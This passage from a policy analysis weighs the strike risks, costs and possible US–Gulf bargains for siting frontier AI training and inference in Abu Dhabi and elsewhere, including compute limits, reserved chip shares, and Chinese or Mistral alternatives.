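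G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. In October Nvidia said AI plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Both companies could be right about the total amount of computing even if the layout changes completely.

The new layout would suit inference better than training. Each site can serve customers on its own, but a training run spread over ten sites would have to work around the slower links between them. The developer would also have ten buildings to guard instead of one, and foreign inspectors might never get into a mountain that held military data.

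Protection will also cost money without guaranteeing safety. Brookings doubts that air defenses and reinforced buildings would reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones, which could attack the power supply instead. Just Security calculated that a data center in the Emirates would earn less than one in the United States if the war delayed construction by six months, raised building costs by 10 percent and added war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment each year. On a $30 billion project, that insurance would cost $150 million a year.

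### What a strike would cost

A strike on a serving site does more harm on the day, while a strike on a training site can delay the next model.

| | Site that only serves models | Site that trains them |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | Customers lose service or move to other sites | No customers lose service |
| Work lost | Unfinished answers | Training since the last saved checkpoint |
| Possible replacement | Spare chips at many other sites | A large cluster with fast internal links |
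| Lasting cost | Lost income and customers | A later release |

A developer that lost a serving site abroad would still have its model, since the original weights are in the United States. It could serve foreign customers from other data centers, with somewhat slower responses. Customers who must keep their data in the country could not use those data centers, so a bank or ministry that chose an Abu Dhabi site for that reason might lose service until someone rebuilt the site.

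The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi equal about a tenth of the power OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025. A developer that size could probably cope with losing that capacity by limiting use for a while. The Emirati government might find it much harder to cope if it relied on the site for most of its work.

A strike during training would destroy less work than one might expect. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and its largest pretraining run took 450,000. Losing everything since the last checkpoint would set such a run back by at most

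250 ÷ 450,000 ≈ 0.06 percent,

or about 80 minutes of a 100-day run. The run's own instability once cost the team 4,217 steps, about 17 times as much.

This assumes a copy of the checkpoint survives elsewhere. The K2 Team sent copies to Amazon's storage service. If an institute in Abu Dhabi stored such copies in Amazon's Emirati data centers, a strike like the one in March could destroy the backup too. An American developer could keep its copies in Virginia.

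Finding another cluster would take much longer than repeating lost work. A company with large clusters in the United States could restart the run there by postponing other research. An Emirati institute with one cluster might have to wait for a new building, and even before the war a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months to build. The host therefore takes a greater risk by training in the Gulf than an American company does.

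Keeping frontier training in the United States would protect the developer's schedule, but it would not take the serving site off Iran's list of targets. The Amazon data centers hit in March provided ordinary cloud services.

### Possible bargains

Washington could offer a host state something in return for leaving frontier training to the United States. The host would compare the offer with what it could get elsewhere.

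#### Guaranteed access

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate for published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends. Governments would have to make these promises, because a developer's contract cannot override a US order. A written promise might still not be enough, since Europe built its own navigation satellites despite its alliance with the United States.

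A key store in Abu Dhabi would make the promise more credible, but the developer would lose its best means of stopping a stolen or misused model. As a compromise, the developer could give the host the key to the current version for a fixed period, such as a year, with no right to the next version. A ministry would then have time to change suppliers.

Such a key would have kept a model running through the 18 days of controls in June 2026, but using the model would have been illegal, so the US government would have to authorize continued use in advance. It might refuse for the models it considers most dangerous, which are also the ones a host would least want to lose.

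#### Smaller national models

Washington could instead accept host states training their own models below a limit, for example 10²⁵ FLOP per model. K2 Horizon's largest model needed about a quarter of that, and pretraining all six models in the family took about 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, which is still less than the limit for one model. This would give host states the local-language support they want and most of the skills they want to develop.

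A fixed compute limit would allow more capable models over time. If methods keep improving at the rate Woodward and Rogoyski cite, in two years a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁵ today. The frontier will presumably have moved as well, so the limit might still serve its purpose. But an official who worries about a particular ability, such as hacking, would have to lower the limit every year, and a host would be unlikely to sign a treaty that tightened automatically.

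A limit below the frontier would also disappoint anyone in Abu Dhabi who wants the best model in the world. MBZUAI describes its models as evidence of Emirati leadership in "frontier-grade" AI. If the government means that literally, no such limit will satisfy it for long.

#### A reserved share of chips

Reserving part of each site for the host's own use would be a good compromise between national models and frontier training. A 20 percent share of a 35,000-chip site would be 7,000 chips. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could pretrain the whole K2 Horizon family in about 15 days but would need almost three years to match Grok 4.

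At the scale of the preliminary 2025 agreement, however, the same percentage would give G42 100,000 chips a year. With one year's share, it could match Grok 4 in about 74 days. The bargain should therefore set a number of chips rather than a percentage, with reviews as models grow. Washington could also put the reserved chips in Virginia, which would let Emirati researchers train large models without a frontier cluster in the Gulf. They would get the experience and the finished weights but would still depend on American permission.

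G42 has little reason to accept 7,000 chips until its license exemption nears expiry in April 2027. Washington could propose such terms to Humain now.

#### Chinese models and Mistral

A host that disliked all three offers could download a Chinese model. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) argues that cheap, capable Chinese models could weaken an American strategy built on chips, and notes that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent already have infrastructure in the region. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes users toward smuggled chips and providers outside Western oversight. Its evidence includes an American case in which smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, but it doesn't study the Gulf.

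The objection is strong if Washington refuses a host reliable access to good models. Once the host has K3's weights, no one can withdraw them, and the host's engineers can adapt them to Arabic. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to serve the model, fewer than the 72 in one Nvidia rack. The host would give up the most in cyber defense. In a test of 41 browser flaws, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20 cases.

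The objection is weaker against a limit on training. As Gomes points out, a country that can run someone else's model cheaply has not gained the capacity to train one. A Gulf state would still need a huge number of chips to train a rival to K3, and China has few to spare. The Emirates also agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American technology, according to the Reuters report. Downloading K3 might not break that promise, but buying a large Huawei cluster almost certainly would. Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from releasing their best models.

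The French developer Mistral would be a politically easier choice. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, has recently increased its commitment to a Paris data center that Mistral will anchor. Just Security sees the investment as a sign that the Emirates wants options outside both the American and Chinese systems. Mistral could be another supplier, and perhaps a partner willing to share more of the training work. But Europe imports its AI chips too, so a training project with Mistral would not free the Emirates from American export rules.
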